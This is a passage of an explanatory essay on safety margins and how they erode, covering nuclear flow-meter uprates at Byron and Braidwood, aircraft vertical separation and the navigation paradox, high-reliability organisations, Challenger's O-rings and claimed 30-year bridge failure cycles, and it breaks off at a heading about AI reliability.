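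The agency also had to work out what the original 2% was for. The 1974 rule said it allowed for "such uncertainties as instrumentation error", which suggests that it covered other things too. NRC searched the records of the original hearings and found no explanation of the figure. An earlier draft had mentioned only instrument error, and nobody who commented on the new rule named another uncertainty that the 2% might cover. NRC concluded that it was for measurement error alone. That was reasonable, but a margin may also have to cover dangers that nobody has listed.

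NRC's stronger argument was that the margin it was giving up was small compared with the others in the accident calculation. For example, the rules add 20% to the standard estimate of the heat that fuel gives off after shutdown, and experiments suggested that the whole method overestimates the peak temperature of the fuel's metal casing by hundreds of degrees Fahrenheit. A 1% change in power would alter that temperature by only about 15 degrees. NRC's *Approved Applications for Power Uprates* lists more than 70 uprates of this kind, nearly all of them between 1% and 2%.

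### The meters at Byron and Braidwood

Some plants used the new meters to recover lost output, without changing their licensed power or the 2% allowance. The traditional flow meter is a *venturi*, a narrow section of pipe in which the water speeds up and its pressure drops. Deposits can build up in it and make the flow seem higher than it is. Operators then think the reactor is at full power when it is slightly below, and the plant produces less than its licence allows. An ultrasonic meter sends sound through the water from outside the pipe and isn't affected by deposits in this way, so plants can use it to correct the venturi reading.

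Engineers at Byron and Braidwood, two Illinois stations with two reactors each, cut margins in this way using an ultrasonic meter called Crossflow. NRC's *Morning Report for March 4, 2004* (2004) says that both stations began using it in 1999, though the operator reported that Byron began in May 2000. NRC staff had approved the meter's design but had not specifically reviewed this use of it, because no uprate was involved.

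Suppose the venturi measures a flow of 100 and the ultrasonic meter measures 98. Staff multiply the venturi's reading by 0.98, find that the reactor seems to be running 2% below its limit, and raise the power until the corrected figure reaches 100%. If the ultrasonic meter is right, the plant has recovered lost output. If the venturi was right, then although the control room shows 100%, the reactor is now about 2% above its licensed power.

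Exelon's *Licensed Maximum Power Level Exceeded Due to Inaccuracies in Feedwater Ultrasonic Flow* (2004) describes how staff at its Byron and Braidwood nuclear plants tested the meters against each other. Four pipes carry feedwater to the steam generators from one common pipe, so the flows in the four should add up to the flow in the common pipe. At Braidwood's first reactor, the figures agreed well enough in May 2003. At Byron's first reactor, they differed by 1.57% in August, more than twice the 0.70% that the test allowed. Byron stopped using the meters' corrections and reduced power.

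The test was less independent than it seemed, because it compared one Crossflow meter with others. Exelon then had specialists measure the flow at Byron by a completely different method, using a radioactive tracer in the water. The tracer showed that the meter on the common pipe was also reading too low, and that the old venturis had been accurate. Estimates of how far the reactors had exceeded their limits therefore rose between NRC's *Event Notification Report for September 2, 2003* (2003) and later reports.

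| Reactor | First estimate above licensed power | Later worst-case estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Byron 1 | 1.5% | 2.62% |
| Byron 2 | 0.6% | 1.88% |
| Braidwood 1 | None, because it passed the test | 1.07% |

The last figure comes from the NRC's *Event Notification Report for March 2, 2004* (2004), which calls it a cautious estimate of what might have happened. By the first estimate, Braidwood's second reactor may have exceeded its limit by up to 0.8%. At Byron 1, the worst-case error was larger than the 2% that the accident rules set aside for measurement errors.

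Exelon first attributed the low readings to pressure pulses in the water, which contaminated the meter's signal, but later called this explanation incomplete. *Leading Edge Flow Measurement (LEFM) OpE search info* (King, 2006), an email from an NRC engineer, passes on warnings from Westinghouse, which sold the meter. Crossflow measures how long small eddies in the water take to travel between two beams of ultrasound. If the same noise affects the signals from both beams, it can shift the measured time in one direction, creating a bias that averaging more readings doesn't remove.

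The correction had shown signs of trouble. It should have stayed within about 0.3% from one calibration to the next, but at these stations it changed by up to about 1%. It also changed with the reactor's power, which it should not have. Technicians usually checked the signal for noise when they installed a meter but did not repeat the check after changes to the plant. Byron had raised its power by 5% in 2001, in an unrelated uprate, and Westinghouse couldn't tell whether the noise had been there before. Exelon blamed a lack of questioning by its staff and their failure to use a diagnostic tool that might have revealed the noise. The NRC's inspectors also found that the company had missed several opportunities to discover the problem.

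The extra power did no known harm. Exelon recalculated the effects of accidents at 102.62% power, with a further 2% for uncertainty, and found that the plant still met the safety criteria. NRC's inspectors rated the violation as having very low safety significance. Larger margins elsewhere in the calculation had covered the mistake, as NRC had expected when it relaxed the 2% rule. Those margins would give less protection if engineers cut them too, justifying each cut by the margins that remained.

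Byron and Braidwood were recovering lost output, but 13 of the 30 American reactors with Crossflow meters had used them to justify an uprate. Fort Calhoun in Nebraska was about to do the same, and in January 2004 NRC approved an increase from 1,500 to 1,524 megawatts of heat. Westinghouse then told the plant's owner that the meter might not be accurate enough. In May, before the plant had used any of the extra power, the owner asked NRC to restore the old limit, and NRC did so a week later.

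By 2007 the Crossflow meter had led to excess power at six plants, according to NRC's *SRXB Hot Topics* (2007). That September the agency suspended its approval of the meter for new uses. NRC objected that the makers had assumed a laboratory calibration would hold in a working plant, without fully estimating the remaining uncertainty. Nobody regularly checked the installed meters against an instrument traceable to a national standard. The makers may have been right about the meter's scatter in tests, but the uprates depended on its bias in service.

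### A second attempt with another meter

The NRC still allowed uprates of this kind. It re-examined a rival ultrasonic meter made by Caldon, later part of Cameron, and found the claims made for it sound. In February 2014 it licensed a 1.6% uprate for each of the four reactors at Byron and Braidwood, based on the Caldon meter. World Nuclear News' *Regulator approves US plant uprates* put the gain at 40 megawatts of electricity for each station.

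The evidence for the new meter was much broader. NRC's draft evaluation, attached to Holden's *Braidwood/Byron MUR Package for Proprietary and Factual Error Review* (2014), describes laboratory tests of 75 such meters in 330 pipe arrangements. On average the meters needed a correction of only 0.2%, with a standard deviation of about 0.4%. The laboratory could not reproduce all the conditions of a hot reactor, but the meter's design let engineers check in the plant whether the flow pattern still matched the calibration.

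Even so, the new meters soon disagreed with other instruments. Between May and September 2011, operators at Byron 1 held power constant by the new meters, while several other measurements rose by 0.2% to 0.3%. This looked like the old problem, and this time the company investigated it for months. It brought in outside engineers, and it stopped and restarted a chemical treatment of the feedwater to see if the readings would change. It never clearly identified the cause. NRC staff concluded that the chemical had probably affected the venturis, that the new meters were sound, and that the difference was within the uncertainty the uprate already allowed for.

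The average difference was about 0.25%. A bias of that size would use up an eighth of the old 2% allowance but two thirds of the 0.37% that remained after the uprate, so the company had good reason to spend months on a discrepancy it could once have ignored.

### A thousand feet at cruising altitude

Aircraft that cross paths at cruising altitude avoid each other by flying at different heights. They measure height by air pressure, which falls more slowly the higher they go. Climbing 1,000 feet near sea level lowers the pressure about three and a half times as much as the same climb at 37,000 feet. The same error in measuring pressure therefore produces a much larger error in height at high altitude. Controllers long kept aircraft 1,000 feet apart vertically up to 29,000 feet and 2,000 feet apart above that.

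By the 1980s altimeters and autopilots had improved, and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, began to study whether the 1,000-foot vertical separation used at lower altitudes would also be enough higher up. The smaller separation, known as *reduced vertical separation minimum*, took effect over part of the North Atlantic in 1997, Europe in 2002, and the United States and South America in 2005. It added six usable levels between 29,000 and 41,000 feet, so more aircraft could fly near the height where they burn least fuel.

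ICAO's target for collisions from any loss of vertical separation is no more than five fatal accidents per billion flight hours, with errors in height-keeping equipment causing no more than half of them. One collision counts as two accidents, so the target amounts to one collision in 400 million flight hours. Analysts estimate the risk because so low a rate can't be confirmed by waiting for collisions. They measure how far aircraft stray from their assigned heights, fit a curve to the errors, and combine it with the number of times aircraft pass over one another. The estimate depends partly on the far tail of the curve, where there are few measurements.

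The rules for altimeters treat bias and scatter separately. For each type of aircraft, the average error may not exceed 80 feet, and the average plus three standard deviations may not exceed 245 feet. Autopilots must normally hold the indicated height to within 65 feet. If two aircraft were both at the 245-foot and 65-foot limits and erred towards each other, 380 feet would still separate them.

Neither pilots nor controllers can see an altimeter's bias, because the autopilot uses the faulty reading to hold the aircraft level and the transponder sends the same reading to controllers. Authorities check the true height independently, with ground stations that locate the aircraft from its radio signals or with portable satellite-navigation receivers on board. Airlines must have a sample of each aircraft type checked regularly. Like the tracer used to check the flow meters at Byron, these methods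 provide an independent measurement, but they were part of the plan from the start.

The monitoring suggests that the equipment is good enough. In several regions, analysts found that the estimated risk from equipment errors was well within its share of the target, but mistakes by pilots and controllers pushed the total risk above the target. Better altimeters don't prevent mistakes such as climbing to the wrong level or crossing into another region without the next controller knowing the aircraft's height.

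Altimeter bias can still cause fatal collisions. On 5 September 2015, an air ambulance carrying seven people over Senegal was assigned a height of 34,000 feet but collided with an oncoming Boeing 737 flying at 35,000 feet. The Boeing landed safely with a damaged wingtip, but the air ambulance flew on without radio contact and crashed into the Atlantic. Investigators found that the air ambulance had a recent history of unrepaired altimeter faults, which had kept the collision-avoidance equipment from giving a warning. With the old spacing of 2,000 feet, the same error would have left about 1,000 feet between the aircraft.

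### When accurate navigation brings aircraft together

A collision over Brazil on 29 September 2006 had a different cause. A new Embraer Legacy business jet was flying north-west towards Manaus at 37,000 feet, while a Gol Boeing 737 flew south-east along the same airway at the same height. The Legacy's left wingtip cut into the Boeing's left wing. All 154 people on the Boeing died, and the seven on the Legacy survived an emergency landing.

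The Legacy's flight plan called for a descent to 36,000 feet over Brasília, where the airway changed direction. But its crew understood that controllers had cleared them to stay at 37,000, and no controller told them to descend. Soon after Brasília, the Legacy's transponder stopped transmitting. Controllers lost its reported altitude, and the collision-avoidance systems on the two aircraft could no longer detect the danger. Attempts at radio contact failed, and the Legacy stayed at the wrong altitude for nearly an hour. Brazilian and American investigators disagreed about how much blame the Legacy's pilots deserved, but both found serious failures in air traffic control.

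The reduced separation did not cause this collision, because 37,000 feet was also a level for south-east-bound traffic under the old spacing, and the Legacy would still have been at the wrong level. Accurate altimeters put the two aircraft at almost exactly the same height, and accurate navigation systems kept them almost exactly on the centre of the airway. Their wings would have missed if the centres of the two aircraft had passed about 30 metres apart.

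In the 1960s, while modelling the risk of collisions over the Atlantic, the British researcher Peter Reich noticed that better navigation can make a collision more likely. This is known as the *navigation paradox*. Accurate navigation keeps aircraft on separate routes apart. But if a mistake has put two aircraft on the same route at the same height, accurate navigation guides them into each other, whereas less accurate navigation would usually leave them far enough off course to miss.

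To estimate the size of the effect, suppose two aircraft meet head-on at exactly the same height, neither sees the other, and they collide if their centres pass within 30 metres sideways. Each aircraft's sideways deviation from the centre of the route follows a bell curve.

| Sideways scatter of each aircraft | Chance of a collision |
|---|---|
| 1,000 metres | 1.7% |
| 100 metres | 17% |
| 20 metres | 71% |

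With a scatter of 20 metres instead of 1,000, the same mistake is about 42 times as likely to end in a collision. The risk from such mistakes would stay constant only if pilots and controllers made them about 42 times less often, or if other safeguards caught far more of them. Precise height-keeping has the same effect vertically. The equipment that makes a separation of 1,000 feet safe for aircraft at different levels also removes the small differences in height that might have kept two aircraft at the same level from colliding.

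The collision over Brazil shows that skill can make a lapse more dangerous even when nobody does what agent B did and uses that skill to justify a thinner margin. The scatter of older navigation had been working as a margin, although the separation rules did not include it as one. A calculation that treated scatter only as a source of danger would have left out the protection lost when navigation became more precise.

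Collision-avoidance equipment makes up for much of this loss, as long as the transponders work. Aviation authorities have also restored some of the scatter. Over the North Atlantic and in other remote airspace, pilots may fly up to two nautical miles to the right of the centre of their route. Suppose that each crew chooses at random between the centre, one mile to the right and two miles to the right. Two aircraft meeting head-on are then in line only if both crews have chosen the centre, which happens one time in nine. With a navigational scatter of 20 metres, the chance of a collision in the table falls from 71% to about 8%. This still requires accurate navigation, because aircraft that strayed uncontrollably by two miles would come closer to traffic on neighbouring routes.

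## How do organisations work close to a limit, and why do some cross it?

Regulators set the separation between aircraft in advance, after years of measurement. In many dangerous workplaces nobody can set the margin in advance, because conditions change by the minute, so the people on duty have to maintain it themselves. In the 1980s a group at the University of California, Berkeley, began to study organisations that seemed to do this unusually well. The group called organisations that run hazardous operations with very few serious accidents *high-reliability organisations*.

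### Landing aircraft with a young crew

The group's best-known example is the American aircraft carrier. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) describe their time aboard carriers in port and at sea. Aircraft take off and land on a short, moving deck crowded with fuel, bombs and running engines. Many of the crew are about 20 years old, and almost the entire crew changes every 40 months. A carrier has no room for wide margins, even though an organisation with so many beginners would seem to need them.

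When an aircraft lands on a carrier, its tail hook catches a cable, and machinery below the deck absorbs the pull. Sailors have to set this machinery for the weight of each aircraft. The cable can pull the hook out if the setting is too heavy, and the aircraft may roll off the end of the deck if it is too light. Four teams each set one of the four machines by hand in separate compartments, so a slip by one team doesn't affect the others. As many as a dozen people around the ship listen in and react at once to anything they don't expect to hear.

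In April 1987 the carrier Enterprise completed its 250,000th landing, after about a million settings, with no record of a wrong setting that had led to the loss of an aircraft. Experienced sailors guessed that the whole fleet had made six or seven serious errors of this kind in 20 years. Rochlin and colleagues therefore put the rate at about one in a million. Nobody records a wrong setting that someone corrects in time, so the figure reflects the skill of the whole system, and individual sailors may make mistakes far more often.

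An aircraft carrier has a steep military hierarchy, but events on the flight deck happen too fast for orders to pass up and down it. Even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck must stop flight operations on seeing a danger, without asking permission, and faces no penalty for being wrong. Roberts, in *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, lists a related habit among the findings from the carriers, air traffic control and a Californian nuclear plant. Decisions follow rank in routine work, but in an emergency they move to whoever has the expertise.

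The crew also trains constantly. Nearly everyone aboard is learning one job while teaching another, and Rochlin and colleagues compare the ship to "one gigantic school". They attribute some of the ship's safety to its high turnover, because newcomers keep questioning routines that a settled crew might stop thinking about. They had no carrier with a stable crew for comparison, so this is a plausible guess.

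To save money, the Navy cut one carrier's preparation by two weeks, and the crew had to finish training during a demanding exercise. The crew managed it, but Rochlin and colleagues saw that the risks to people and equipment were higher. They warn that the Navy is a "can-do" organisation whose people hate to admit that they are not ready. Such a crew may keep accepting work after its skill has begun to fall short.

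### Spare options as a margin

The crew uses much of its skill to maintain spare capacity. Units on the ship's bridge normally work below full capacity, so that if one fails, the others can take over its tasks without being overwhelmed. Many officers can also do several jobs besides their own.

Space on the deck is another reserve. The crew plans aircraft movements on a scale model, and one of the researchers who tried it blocked the deck so thoroughly that a real crew would have had to push an aircraft overboard to clear it. No aircraft had collided, but there were no useful moves left. A skilled handler has to notice that the moves are running out long before anything collides.

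Emery Roe and Paul Schulman found the same kind of skill among the people who run California's electricity grid. The state opened its electricity market to competition in the late 1990s, and in 2001 power became so scarce that operators ordered rolling blackouts on several days. Supply and demand on a grid have to match from moment to moment. Operators can't control the weather, a distant line failure or how many people turn on their air conditioning, but they can order power stations to produce more or less, call up reserve generators or reroute power. They can also quickly reverse an instruction that doesn't work.

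*A control room metric for evaluating success and failure in high reliability* (2017) describes how control-room operators work differently as conditions worsen.

| Conditions | Options | What the operators do |
|---|---|---|
| Stable | Many | Prepare alternatives in advance ("just-in-case") |
| Unstable | Many | Improvise and invent new options ("just-in-time") |
| Unstable | Few | Patch the immediate problem at high risk ("just-for-now") |
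| Emergency | Almost none | Impose a single plan on everyone in the network ("just-this-way") |

A rolling blackout belongs in the last row. Operators cut off some customers for a while because the whole grid might otherwise collapse. They deliberately fail at their ordinary task to avoid crossing a limit with much worse consequences.

Suppose the operators of a power grid have three reserve stations, and over one evening three working stations break down. Each time, they start a reserve, and no customer notices anything. But after the third breakdown, the next failure will cause a blackout. The crisis has already begun for the operators, because they have run out of options, although for the public it begins only when the lights go out. A regulator who counted only blackouts would rate the grid just as reliable after the third breakdown as before the first.

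Using this margin also takes skill. A reserve generator is useless to an operator who doesn't recognise the problem it could solve. The paper therefore treats anything that disrupts the operators' understanding of the situation, such as a faulty forecasting program, as the start of a crisis. According to the paper, leaders can also make matters worse by imposing rigid rules on people who need to change course quickly. After the 1989 San Francisco earthquake, a utility director attributed a fast recovery to supervisors mostly staying out of the way.

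### Two nuclear plants after a budget cut

Reserves cost money, so a budget cut can reveal how much an organisation's skill depends on them. Marcus and Nichols (1999), in *On the Edge*, studied two American nuclear facilities of similar age with the same reactor technology, which they called Medallion Juncture and Peninsula Haven (both invented names). Industry experts considered Medallion world class, while Peninsula was among the most troubled in the country. The researchers interviewed 24 people from the two management teams in 1992 and 1994.

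At first, Medallion's staff looked for faults before they caused problems. They examined every major component every five years and inspected some equipment more than its supplier said was necessary. Before each planned shutdown they repaired as many small faults as they could, so that they had more time to deal with unexpected problems once the reactor was off. Five of the first six people the facility had hired still worked there. Peninsula's staff dealt with each task as it came up. After an incident, the company typically hired consultants, replaced the senior managers and started a new programme, then moved on before the programme was established.

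Both owners then demanded lower costs. Medallion's managers had to cut their budget by as much as 4%. The engineers took on more work and doubted they could stay as watchful. The plant also automated a task that had required close attention from operators. When a problem developed, some people present noticed it, but those in charge did not acknowledge it. The newer staff were less experienced and less willing to speak up. On a carrier, a sailor who noticed such a problem would have had a duty to stop the work.

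The NRC sent a special team to Medallion, and managers responded by adding supervision and checks. Medallion had begun to work somewhat like Peninsula, reacting to problems after they appeared. Peninsula, meanwhile, cut the number of its senior reactor operators and their retraining time. It also gave preventive maintenance a low priority, but neither facility had a catastrophe.

The budget cut may not explain all of Medallion's decline, because its equipment was wearing out and its experienced staff were ageing at the same time. Any of these changes could have made the others worse. The evidence comes mostly from managers' own accounts, and nobody could directly measure how close either facility was to an accident.

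Records from the wider industry show a similar pattern. Among 74 plants between 1980 and 1985, those whose owners had low profits tended to have more *significant events* in the following period. These include unexpected plant behaviour, complicated shutdowns and damage to important safety equipment. Marcus and Nichols advise caution, because the analysis used many variables for so few plants.

### Are some accidents normal?

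The sociologist Charles Perrow doubted that any amount of skill could make certain technologies safe. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that two properties make serious accidents inevitable. One is *interactive complexity*, in which parts of a system affect one another in ways that nobody planned or can quickly understand. The other is *tight coupling*, in which each event sets off the next too fast for anyone to step in.

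Perrow developed the idea after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but a light in the control room suggested that it had closed. The operators concluded that the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. The operators were trained, and their response would have been right if the valve had closed. Perrow added that backup equipment can make such accidents more likely, because it gives the system more parts that can interact.

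Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, agree that complexity is dangerous but find that Perrow's classification predicts accidents badly. He placed aircraft and nuclear weapons among the complex, tightly coupled systems, which he considered the most prone to accidents. Yet airliners seldom crash, and no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident. He rated manufacturing as much less prone to accidents, although oil refineries and chemical plants have many. Perrow admitted that he might have judged some systems' complexity partly from how often they failed, which would make the argument circular.

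Perrow could reply that a few good decades don't refute him, because he expected catastrophes to be extremely rare. But then it is hard to say what safety record would refute him. Leveson and colleagues think the answer depends on the design of each system, because engineers can often choose looser coupling. Air traffic controllers, for example, keep aircraft far enough apart to leave time to correct a mistake before it causes an accident.

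Their more damaging criticism of the Berkeley group is that an accident can happen even when every part is reliable, which in engineering means that it does what its specification requires. In 1999 the Mars Polar Lander unfolded its legs during its descent, which produced a brief false signal, as engineers knew it would. The software treated the signal as a landing, as its specification required, and shut off the engines too early, so the craft crashed. Testing the legs and the software separately, however carefully, would have found both working correctly.

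The organisations in the Berkeley studies also worked in unusually favourable conditions. Their people had nearly complete technical knowledge, and the technology changed slowly. The researchers watched aircraft carriers in peacetime, when a captain could delay flights or send aircraft elsewhere. So some of the safety that seemed to come from skill may have come from generous margins. Rochlin and colleagues noted in a footnote that civil air traffic controllers, for example, deliberately stay far from the limit.

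The right of junior sailors to stop operations may not transfer to other organisations. A pilot who abandons a landing on a carrier usually flies off over empty sea. At a busy airport, the same decision can take an aircraft into the path of another leaving on a crossing runway, and Leveson and colleagues report recent near misses of this kind. Anyone can safely have the right to stop a process if stopping is always safe, but otherwise the person needs to know what is happening elsewhere.

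Another problem is that the researchers picked only organisations with excellent safety records and looked for what these had in common. Staff at organisations with terrible records might also have trained constantly and checked one another's work, and the studies would not have shown it.

Members of the Berkeley group have conceded much of this. *High-reliability organizations invest in resilience* (Dekker, Zimmermann and Woods, 2022) reports La Porte's 1996 conclusion that the traits might be necessary but not sufficient for high reliability. Roberts acknowledges that most research in the field still chooses organisations by their success, and that her group studied only parts of larger organisations. Dekker and colleagues also accept that reliable parts do not make a safe system, and they put more weight on *resilience*, the ability to adapt to surprises. They cite the crew of United Airlines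 Flight 232, who lost all normal steering in 1989 but reached a runway by varying the thrust of the two remaining engines. More than 180 people survived.

Later studies answer some of the other objections. The grid operators Roe and Schulman studied worked in a new market with unstable supplies, so the skills were not confined to calm conditions. Marcus and Nichols included a plant with a poor record and followed a good one as its position worsened. Neither study is a full test. That would require researchers to choose many organisations before knowing how safe they would be.

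The long-term record of naval aviation can't settle the question either. Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind* reports that the US Navy lost 776 aircraft in 1954 and only seven in 2015. By then it had far fewer aircraft and had redesigned its carriers. On an angled deck, a pilot who misses every cable can take off again and make another attempt. This option has probably saved many lives, and it requires no special culture among the crew.

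Perrow and the Berkeley group may both be right, but about different kinds of error. A crew's checks can catch a wrong setting because somebody knows the right one, but they do little about a combination of events that nobody has recognised as dangerous. In either case, people need time and spare options to recover, and organisations often give these up first.

### Small savings and silent risks

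The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen modelled an organisation's work as moving around inside three boundaries. If it crosses the first, the work costs too much and the organisation goes bankrupt. If it crosses the second, people have more work than they can do. If it crosses the third, there is an accident. Managers move the work away from the first boundary by cutting costs, and workers move it away from the second by finding easier ways to do the job. Both pressures tend to move the organisation towards an accident unless something counteracts them.

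People learn about costs and workload every day, but as Marcus and Nichols point out, the signals near the safety boundary are weaker and harder to interpret, and no single instrument shows how close the boundary is. Suppose a plant performs a dangerous operation once a day, with errors that follow a bell curve, and starts with a margin of five standard deviations.

| Margin (standard deviations) | Chance of an accident within a year |
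|---|---|
| 5 | 0.01% |
| 4 | 1.2% |
| 3 | 39% |

If managers cut the margin from five to four, they will almost certainly see a year of savings and no accident. That experience seems to support another cut of the same size, but the second cut would be far more dangerous than the first.

Backup systems can hide the drift even better, because losing one usually has no visible effect. Before the gas leak that killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984, at least seven safety systems at the pesticide plant were out of operation, including a refrigeration unit and equipment for neutralising escaping gas.

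Several organisations can also use up one margin between them. In March 1987 the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open. Water flooded the car deck and the ship capsized within minutes, killing 193 people. Rasmussen's analysis, which Leveson and colleagues reproduce, traces the accident to separate decisions about ship and harbour design, cargo, passengers, the timetable and the running of the ship. For example, the loading ramp was too low for the ferry's upper deck, so the crew took on water to lower the bow. The timetable encouraged them to leave before the ship had regained its normal height. Each decision made sense to the people who took it, but none of them could see how much of the margin the others had already used.

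The pressures in Rasmussen's model can be resisted, and regulators and frightened managers can push an organisation back from the boundary. Between 1985 and 1989, American nuclear plants on the NRC's list of suspected poor performers raised their spending on operations and maintenance by 77%, compared with 36% at other plants. From 1985 to 1988, as spending rose across the industry, the number of significant events fell. Other changes may have contributed to the fall, but it shows that an industry does not inevitably drift towards disaster.

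### The O-rings on Challenger

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, and its seven astronauts died. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint, with the second as a backup for the first. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan used the case to describe the *normalisation of deviance*, in which people gradually come to accept something their own standards once ruled out.

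The designers intended that hot gas would never damage the rings, but it partly eroded one on the second shuttle flight, in 1981. Engineers studied the damage, calculated that a ring could lose more material and still seal the joint, and judged the risk acceptable. When later flights came back with damage, the engineers compared it with the damage they had already accepted. Vaughan found that they did this openly, through NASA's formal reviews, and largely followed the rules. In her account, accepting the damage did not require anyone to gamble knowingly with the astronauts' lives.

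NASA officials argued that since an O-ring on the space shuttle had eroded only a third of the way to failure, it had a safety factor of three. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission that investigated the Challenger accident, rejected this use of the term because the designers had expected no erosion. "Erosion was a clue that something was wrong," he wrote. Nobody understood why the erosion was worse on some flights than others, so officials could not know that the next flight would stay within the limit.

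The night before Challenger's launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters warned that cold might stiffen the rings, and recommended waiting. Their managers overruled them after NASA officials challenged the evidence. The temperatures of the flights with ring damage showed no clear pattern on their own. The commission later included the flights without damage and found that rings had been damaged on all four flights with joints at 63 °F (17 °C) or below, but on only three of the 20 flights with joints at 66 °F (19 °C) or above. The air was at about 36 °F (2 °C) when Challenger took off.

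The backup ring also made the decision easier because, as Leveson and colleagues explain, it gave managers confidence that the shuttle would survive even if the first ring failed in the cold. But the failures were not independent, and when the first ring failed, so did the second. Marcus and Nichols also point to money, listing cuts to NASA's safety spending and a fall in quality-control staff at the Marshall Space Flight Center from 615 to 88. This need not conflict with Vaughan's explanation, since people can come to accept a danger more easily when fewer colleagues have the job of questioning it.

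The difficulty with her concept is that engineers often have good reason to relax a standard. The NRC did so with the 2% power allowance, but only after asking what the allowance was for and checking what other margins would remain. NASA's engineers had tests and calculations too, but they didn't know what controlled the erosion, and no earlier launch had taken place in weather as cold as Challenger's. This gap in their knowledge is easier to see now than it was then.

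### When improvement becomes output

An organisation may also lose its margin because it gets better at its work. David Woods and other safety researchers call this the *law of stretched systems*: people soon use any improvement to demand more output or a faster pace. This resembles risk compensation in drivers, except that the person who decides to use up the margin may not be the one doing the work.

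The carriers fit this description. Moving aircraft around would be much easier and safer with fewer aboard, but a warship needs as many as it can handle. Rochlin and colleagues explain that a fighting force generally treats its willingness to accept this trade-off as a measure of competence. A crew that learns to manage a crowded deck may therefore get more aircraft.

Bridges can be overloaded in the same way. *"Good Enough" Bridges Aren't Good Enough* (Petroski, 2016) describes how the railway bridges of the 1860s had to bear heavier and heavier trains, and many needed strengthening or replacing within a decade or two. Modern engineers design road bridges for the heaviest lorries the law allows, plus a safety factor, but legislators can later raise the legal weight without changing the bridges. The safety factor usually prevents a collapse, so the lorries keep running, but the bridges wear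 out sooner than planned.

"Law" is too strong a word, though, because American nuclear plants had fewer significant events in the late 1980s while also becoming more productive. An improvement can increase both output and safety if the organisation doesn't use all of it to raise output.

### Does a major bridge fail every 30 years?

In 1977 Paul Sibly and Alastair Walker described how success might reduce the safety margins of an entire profession. They examined 143 structural accidents and picked out a series of bridge failures. In each case, they argued, engineers had extended a familiar design until something they had been able to ignore caused the bridge to fail.

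| Year | Bridge | Type | What became decisive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1847 | Dee, England | Trussed iron girder | Sideways twisting of the beams |
| 1879 | Tay, Scotland | Truss | Force of the wind |
| 1907 | Quebec, Canada | Cantilever | Buckling of compressed parts |
| 1940 | Tacoma Narrows, United States | Suspension | Motion caused by the wind |
| 1970 | Milford Haven, Wales, and West Gate, Australia | Steel box girder | Buckling of imperfect steel plates |

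The Tacoma Narrows Bridge fits the argument best. *The 30 year failure cycle* (Brady, 2013) recounts that engineers in the 1850s knew wind could shake a suspension bridge to pieces, so they stiffened the deck with trusses and extra cables. This worked so well that later designers stopped worrying about wind and gradually removed the stiffening. The deck at Tacoma weighed less than 6,000 pounds per foot, compared with 31,000 on the George Washington Bridge, and was less than half as wide relative to its span. Other suspension bridges had already begun to sway. The designer had followed the accepted method, but the profession had forgotten that the old margin of stiffness protected bridges against wind.

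The Tay Bridge fits this pattern less well. Petroski notes in American Scientist (2004) that none of its individual spans was longer than engineers of the time were used to. The head of the inquiry called the bridge "badly designed, badly constructed, and badly maintained", which suggests ordinary bad work more than a good method taken too far.

The dates are 32, 28, 33 and 30 years apart. Sibly and Walker suggested that one generation of engineers might take about 30 years to lose touch with the next. They offered the timing as a point for discussion and admitted that it might be a coincidence. If the three middle dates had fallen at random between 1847 and 1970, the chance that every gap would be at least 28 years would be less than one in 1,000.

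But that calculation assumes that nobody chose the failures, and Sibly and Walker had many to choose from. If suitable failures happen at random, once every two years on average, someone who starts with any one of them has about a 95% chance of finding another between 28 and 33 years later, and about an 80% chance of finding a chain of five spaced that way. If they happen only once every ten years, the chance of such a chain falls to about 4% for a given starting point, though the searcher can also try other starting points and intervals. The result depends on which failures count as suitable, and nobody had settled that in advance.

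Failures that the series leaves out are easy to find. UNC Charlotte's *Bridge Failure Cases* describes two bridges that collapsed after decades of service. The bridge at Point Pleasant fell in 1967, close to the expected date, killing 46 people. The Mianus River bridge fell in 1983, in the middle of a supposedly quiet period, and investigators blamed poor inspection and maintenance.

A prediction tests a pattern more fairly than a search through old cases does. The Geophysical Institute's *Bridge into Troubled Waters* reports that Petroski extended the pattern in the 1990s and predicted that a major cable-stayed bridge, a type in which straight cables run from the towers directly to the deck, would fail catastrophically around 2000. By 2004 no completed cable-stayed bridge had done so. Petroski then proposed that two footbridges had fulfilled the prediction, the Passerelle Solferino in Paris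 and the Millennium Bridge in London. They opened in 1999 and 2000 and soon closed because they swayed under pedestrians, but neither collapsed.

After a motorway bridge in Minneapolis collapsed in 2007, Petroski said in *The Man Who Predicted the Bridge Collapse. Kind Of* (Grayson, 2007) that it "might still be in the range". Brady later reported that Petroski thought the collapse did not fit the cycle, because undersized connecting plates had caused it rather than a new kind of behaviour. Petroski nevertheless used it as an example in 2016. His original prediction, about cable-stayed bridges around 2000, was wrong. The prediction becomes very hard to get wrong if it can also be met by a different type of bridge, by swaying instead of collapse, or seven years late.

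Sibly and Walker's idea about forgotten limits could still be right without the 30-year cycle. To test it, researchers would need to include designs that engineers extended successfully. Cable-stayed bridges now have spans of more than 1,100 metres, and when their cables began to vibrate, engineers fitted dampers to many of them. Petroski worries that this success has made engineers too confident, since they may not fully understand the vibrations. So far, though, they have acted on the warnings in time, unlike the designers of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge.

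Most bridge failures have more ordinary causes. Engineers Ireland's *Why do bridges fail* describes a study by Wardhana and Hadipriono of 503 American bridge failures between 1989 and 2000, a count that includes partial collapses and serious distortion. Floods and other effects of water caused 53% of them, and design errors only 2.6%. That 2.6% is still about 13 failures in 12 years in one country, which gives anyone looking for a regular pattern among design failures many cases from which to select ones that fit.

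## Do AI systems become more reliable as they become more capable?

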